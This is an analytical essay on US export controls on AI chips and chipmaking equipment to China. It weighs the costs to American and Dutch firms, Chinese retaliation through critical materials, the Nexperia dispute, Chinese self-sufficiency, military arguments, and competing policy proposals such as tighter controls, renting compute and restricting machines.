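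A sudden ban could cost Nvidia more in a slump, since it orders parts far ahead. In a 2026 interview with Jensen Huang, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put Nvidia's purchase commitments at almost $100 billion. If demand elsewhere were weak, Nvidia would have to pay for wafers and memory it couldn't use.

Most of the large sales losses that toolmakers expected didn't happen. After the October 2022 rule, Applied Materials forecast losing up to $2.5 billion of sales in its next fiscal year, Lam Research $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and KLA $600 million to $900 million. Chinese fabs then bought so many tools for older processes that all three companies' sales in China grew. Applied's rose from $7.3 billion in fiscal 2022 to $10.1 billion in fiscal 2024. Some of this buying was stockpiling, so the rule may only have delayed the losses.

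American toolmakers also faced a stricter rule than their competitors. According to *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), the three companies had to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines at once, while foreign toolmakers only had to withdraw staff with American passports.

ASML has lost little from the ban on EUV sales to China so far, because TSMC, Samsung and the memory makers buy the machines instead. The MATCH Act, a bill that would extend controls on DUV machines, is a bigger threat to the company. It puts $9 billion of sales at risk, about a quarter of what ASML sold in 2025. ASML spends about a seventh of its revenue on research, so $9 billion of sales supports about $1.3 billion of research a year. The loss would be smaller if other customers bought some of the machines.

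### When a customer goes on the Entity List

Company forecasts can't show what would have happened without a control. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, tried to find out by studying American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. They compared each affected supplier with other American exporters to China in the same industry and of similar size, from three years before the listing to three years after:

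effect = change at affected suppliers − change at similar exporters

Subtracting similar exporters' revenue growth from affected suppliers' growth removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as an industry slump. If affected suppliers' revenue grew by 2 percent while similar exporters' revenue grew by 11 percent, the effect would be −9 percentage points. The two groups had gained and lost Chinese customers at similar rates before the listings, which makes the comparison more credible.

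The paper uses daily share prices to estimate how each supplier's shares normally move with the market, then adds up the deviations from that pattern between ten days before the announcement and twenty days after it.

| Outcome | Estimated effect on affected suppliers |
|---|---|
| Share price | −2.5% |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Operating profit | −25% of its average level |
| Cash flow | −20% of its average level |
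| Employees | −6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers | +50 to 75% |
| New Chinese customers | −60 to 68% |

The 156 suppliers in the share-price sample lost an average of $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion in total. Banks also lent to affected suppliers on worse terms. Three years later, the suppliers hadn't replaced the lost customers at home or in friendly countries.

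After a listing, suppliers cut ties with more unlisted customers, which is perhaps the most useful finding for a regulator. Suppliers may have feared that these customers would be listed next or would pass goods on to a listed company. Either way, the listing led suppliers to give up more business than the rule required.

These results need some care when applied to AI chips. The share-price data end in 2022, so they mostly describe listings of individual companies, many in telecoms and electronics, rather than rules covering a whole class of chips. Unlike Nvidia now, most of those suppliers had no queue of other buyers. BIS also listed some Chinese customers several times, under different names or subsidiaries. The paper's main yearly estimates leave out 17 of 156 cases because the first listing of such a customer wasn't the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. That could make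 the average damage look larger, although Crosignani and colleagues report similar but noisier results with those cases included.

The $130 billion may not have been a permanent loss. In *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a later paper on American mutual funds, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli find that affected suppliers' share prices recovered. Funds had been selling these shares and those of other exporters to China, and prices may have risen once the selling eased. In that case the first estimate exaggerated the damage. The recovery could also mean that investors were demanding a higher return for holding risky companies, which would be a lasting cost to the suppliers. The falls in revenue and employment don't depend on which explanation is right.

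### Gallium, rare earths and a Dutch chipmaker

China can retaliate because it dominates the supply of several materials that chipmakers need in small amounts.

| Material | Use in chipmaking | Importance for AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Wafers for radio chips, power chips and lasers | Power supplies and optical links, but not the main logic dies |
| Germanium | Silicon-germanium layers in advanced transistors | Logic dies, in very small amounts, and optical fibre |
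| Antimony | Changing how some silicon wafers conduct | Minor, and more important for ammunition and infrared sensors |
| Graphite | Hot parts of the furnaces that grow silicon crystals | All silicon wafers |
| Rare earths | Polishing wafers, coating etching chambers, and magnets in the motors of lithography machines | All advanced chips |

China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced its controls on HBM, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

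Cutting off supplies of a cheap material doesn't necessarily do much economic damage, even when one country has a near-monopoly on it. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by about $3.4 billion, roughly 0.01 percent of GDP. Buyers also got around China's ban. American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico jumped, so Chinese officials now have to deal with diversion too.

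Rare earths gave Beijing much more leverage. In April 2025 it answered new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week that May because it couldn't get enough magnets. In October, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to majority-owned affiliates, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Officials would review case by case any use in chips of 14 nm or finer.

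President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, but by early November the two governments had agreed to a truce. The United States suspended its affiliates rule, and China suspended the October controls and the gallium ban. By threatening to restrict its own exports, Beijing had gotten an American export control suspended. That may matter more to a regulator than the price of gallium, because any new rule now puts existing ones at risk.

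The dispute over Nexperia shows how far the damage can spread. Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes transistors and diodes. Many of these parts are worth a few cents, and carmakers use them by the hundred. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the Entity List since December 2024, and the affiliates rule would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. The day after BIS announced that rule, the Dutch government took powers over the company's decisions. It cited serious failings in how Nexperia was run, but court documents showed that American officials had wanted the chief executive replaced.

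China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, and several carmakers had to cut production. The plant had handled about 70 percent of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, but the company stayed divided. Its Chinese arm started looking for other sources of wafers that quarter and had resumed work at Dongguan by September 2026.

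The dispute between Nexperia and Wingtech is still in court and has not limited China's AI compute. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants. A Dutch court has ordered Wingtech not to interfere, with penalties of up to €300 million, but Wingtech says the ruling has no effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that court-appointed officials are looking for buyers for a stake in Nexperia.

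Beijing's response to the November 2026 rule on remote access has been mild so far. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, China extended its pause on the gallium ban, which was due to expire on 27 November. The pause now runs until 10 January, when other parts of the truce also expire, the Straits Times reports. China has given up very little by extending it, because it can decide again in six weeks.

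Beijing may be showing this restraint because Xi Jinping has a Communist Party congress to prepare for in 2027 and is due to meet Trump again in December. Chinese officials may also be waiting to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing keeps "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American measure goes further.

### Chinese self-sufficiency before and after the controls

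China's plans for a chip industry are much older than the export controls meant to hold that industry back, although critics often argue that the controls created it. A state programme for chipmaking tools began in 2008, and the Big Fund, the government's main chip investment fund, followed in 2014. In 2015 the *Made in China 2025* plan set a target of meeting 70 percent of the country's needs for key components and materials within ten years. China missed its targets for chips by a wide margin.

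Money kept flowing after the controls, and somewhat faster. The Big Fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, so the increase was 47 percent the first time and 69 percent the second. The accounts of China's two leading toolmakers give a closer look at what changed:

| Revenue (billions of yuan) | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 | Yearly growth 2018–2021 | Yearly growth 2021–2024 |
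|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | 3.3 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 43% | 46% |
| AMEC | 1.6 | 3.1 | 9.1 | 24% | 43% |
| Both | 5.0 | 12.8 | 38.9 | 37% | 45% |

Naura grew almost as fast before the October 2022 controls as after them, while AMEC's growth sped up a lot. If the two companies had kept growing at their combined earlier rate, they would have sold about 33 billion yuan of equipment in 2024 instead of 38.9 billion. By this measure, the controls added about 6 billion yuan, or $800 million, to their sales that year. Chinese buyers spent $38 billion on foreign toolmakers' products and services in the same year.

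This estimate could be too low because the United States listed Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so some controls were already in place in the earlier years. It could also be too high because China was building many new fabs after 2021 and would have needed more tools anyway.

Evidence from individual companies suggests that export controls have a real but limited effect. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies lost American suppliers, formed new relationships with Chinese ones, and bought more from foreign companies that the controls didn't cover. Their total number of suppliers didn't change significantly. That number doesn't measure the quality of the replacements, however, since a fab that swaps an American inspection tool for a worse Chinese one still has the same number of suppliers.

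The controls probably helped Chinese toolmakers most by giving them customers. Before 2022, a Chinese fab had little reason to risk its yield on an unproven local machine when it could buy one from Applied Materials. State money could pay for development but couldn't give engineers experience running their tools in a busy fab, which became possible when the controls made leading fabs willing to try local machines.

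China has been slower than some expected to develop the hardest chipmaking machines. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a Huawei plan to "design-out" American components, and cites reports that the company aimed to make 5 nm chips with its own EUV machine by 2026 and mass-produce them by 2027. The Chinese EUV prototype reported in December 2025 hadn't yet made a working chip. So the controls have sped up substitution where China already had competitive companies, as in etching and deposition, but China still hasn't been able to replace ASML.

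### The military case

The official reason for the controls is military, and there is evidence that China's armed forces want American AI chips. CSET searched Chinese military procurement records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for AI chips. American companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Xilinx designed nearly all of the 97 chips in those contracts. In January 2024 Reuters reported on tenders issued after the ban, in which military bodies and universities bought restricted Nvidia chips a few at a time. One army unit in Wuxi wanted three A100s and one H100.

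The army's chip purchases are hard to prevent because they are small. Even 10,000 H100s would be only about half a percent of the compute inside China, and Beijing could supply the army before any internet company. A limit on national supply would therefore probably cause shortages for other buyers first. Public tenders probably miss secret purchases, but larger secret purchases would make the army's supply even harder to restrict.

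Most weapons don't need AI accelerators. A missile or radar can stay in service for decades with its original processors. In 2022, the British defence institute RUSI examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, many of them ordinary parts also used in civilian products. Controls on AI accelerators would not have covered those components.

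A better military argument for the controls is that they limit the models civilian companies train, which an army can also use. Norinco, a Chinese state arms maker, presented a self-driving military vehicle in 2025 that it said used DeepSeek's technology. A model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an army. Chinese models have scored well below American ones on cyberattack tests. If limited compute accounts for part of that gap, the controls have some military effect even though the army can get all the chips it wants.

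But this argument works only if the controls hold back China's civilian AI industry as a whole. The burden on hospitals, online shops and universities is therefore part of how the policy works, and better licensing can't remove it. Someone who supports the controls on these grounds has to believe that general AI capability will matter a great deal to military power.

### The case for tighter controls

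McGuire, who served on President Biden's National Security Council, believes that selling chips to China gives away the only large American advantage in AI. In his view China equals or surpasses the United States in every other part of AI, including research talent, data and electricity. He also expects chip sales to help Chinese cloud companies compete abroad. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones when he wrote, and he attributes the difference mainly to China's lack of chips.

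Anthropic made a similar case to the Commerce Department in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It cited Epoch AI's finding that American developers had increased their training compute fivefold a year since late 2021, and Chinese developers only threefold. Over four years, that difference would produce a nearly eightfold gap, or (5/3)⁴. The controls may not explain all of it, since Chinese developers could probably have trained bigger models than they did.

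Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter controls because it competes with Chinese developers for customers and with all other buyers for scarce chips, though this doesn't make its argument for the controls wrong. The argument mostly depends on whether a lead of a few months matters. Anthropic expected powerful AI as early as late 2026 or 2027 and thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage. If AI spreads more gradually, with rivals copying each advance within a year, a delay of a few months matters much less.

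The November 2026 rule illustrates how much delay a further control could cause. The Straits Times cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggling. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, losing a third of their compute would set Chinese developers back by about 12 × ln(1.5) / ln(5), or 3 months. Losing the smuggled chips as well would increase the delay to nearly 4 months. Both estimates assume perfect enforcement.

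### The case for renting and selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to keep Chinese developers on American technology. He also told Dwarkesh Patel that export restrictions force one layer of the American AI industry to give up a market for the benefit of another. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument.

SemiAnalysis, which sells research on chip supply, makes a stronger case for renting chips to Chinese developers than for selling them. Its essay *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, O'Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that when Chinese developers use chips abroad, American companies earn the profits, and the United States can monitor the developers and could cut off their access almost instantly. The United States has no such control over chips shipped to China. The essay adds that American start-ups rely on open models and software from Chinese developers,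 so a ban would hurt those start-ups too.

The argument depends on whether anyone monitors the customers who rent compute. BIS generally did not restrict remote access until November 2026, and estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent from American clouds differ more than tenfold. A government can't supervise customers it can't identify. Cutting off access is also too late once a developer has downloaded a finished model. Renting would be a much better policy if cloud companies had to identify large customers and report big training runs, so that officials could intervene before a run was complete.

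### The case for restricting machines first

Another option is to focus controls more on chipmaking equipment than on chips. The SemiAnalysis essay favors limits like those in the MATCH Act over a ban on remote access, though it also praises the Biden administration's worldwide chip rules. American toolmakers have their own reason to support matching controls, which would bind their Dutch and Japanese competitors.

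Chipmaking equipment stays useful for longer than chips do. Suppose new equipment lets a Chinese fab process 1,000 more advanced wafers a month for ten years, or 120,000 wafers in total. At 25 Ascend 950s per wafer and 0.5 H100e per chip, those wafers would provide 1.5 million H100e, if China had enough HBM. That is more than the roughly one million H200s that the January 2026 rule would have allowed, most of which would be obsolete before the ten years ended.

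Machine controls have the disadvantage of working slowly. If the next two years are decisive, as Anthropic thought in 2025, a rule that mainly reduces Chinese output in 2029 comes too late. For anyone who expects a longer contest, restricting machines looks like the most effective of these policies relative to its cost, particularly for machines that make HBM, because memory is the current limit on China's production.

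Dutch and Japanese companies dispute an important part of this, the ban on servicing. According to Goujon and colleagues, they argue that Chinese engineers already know the machines well enough to take over, so a ban would deprive foreign toolmakers of income and of their view of what Chinese fabs are doing, while Chinese competitors gained experience. The companies have an interest in saying so, but nobody has tested the claim at scale. The ban would be worth its cost if SMIC's output fell within months of losing ASML's help, but otherwise the Netherlands would have given up a large business for very little.

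### Objections from China and third countries

China's government argues that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back ordinary competitors and interferes with other countries' trade. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry also accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction". The complaint about national security has some merit, because the controls fall mostly on civilians. The complaint about interfering with other countries' trade is less convincing now that China has drafted a similar rule for rare earths.

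Beijing's case depends on whether anyone can separate civilian from military users in China. Beijing could strengthen that case by letting outsiders inspect data centres, but it has little interest in doing so, and its policy of military-civil fusion aims to bring the two sectors closer together.

South Korea is concerned about its companies' factories in China. Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their ordinary memory there and need American permission to bring in tools. In 2025, the United States replaced their standing permission with yearly approvals. Refusing one would hurt two of the three companies that supply nearly all the world's HBM, during a memory shortage that already limits American AI companies.

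Malaysia and the other four countries added to the licence list in November complain mainly of unequal treatment, since local companies need licences that their American competitors don't. The United States can answer that large numbers of chips seem to have reached China through the region. How much the rule harms honest companies there will depend on how quickly BIS handles their applications. A few weeks' wait would be a nuisance, but if applications took a year, American cloud companies would gain much of the market.
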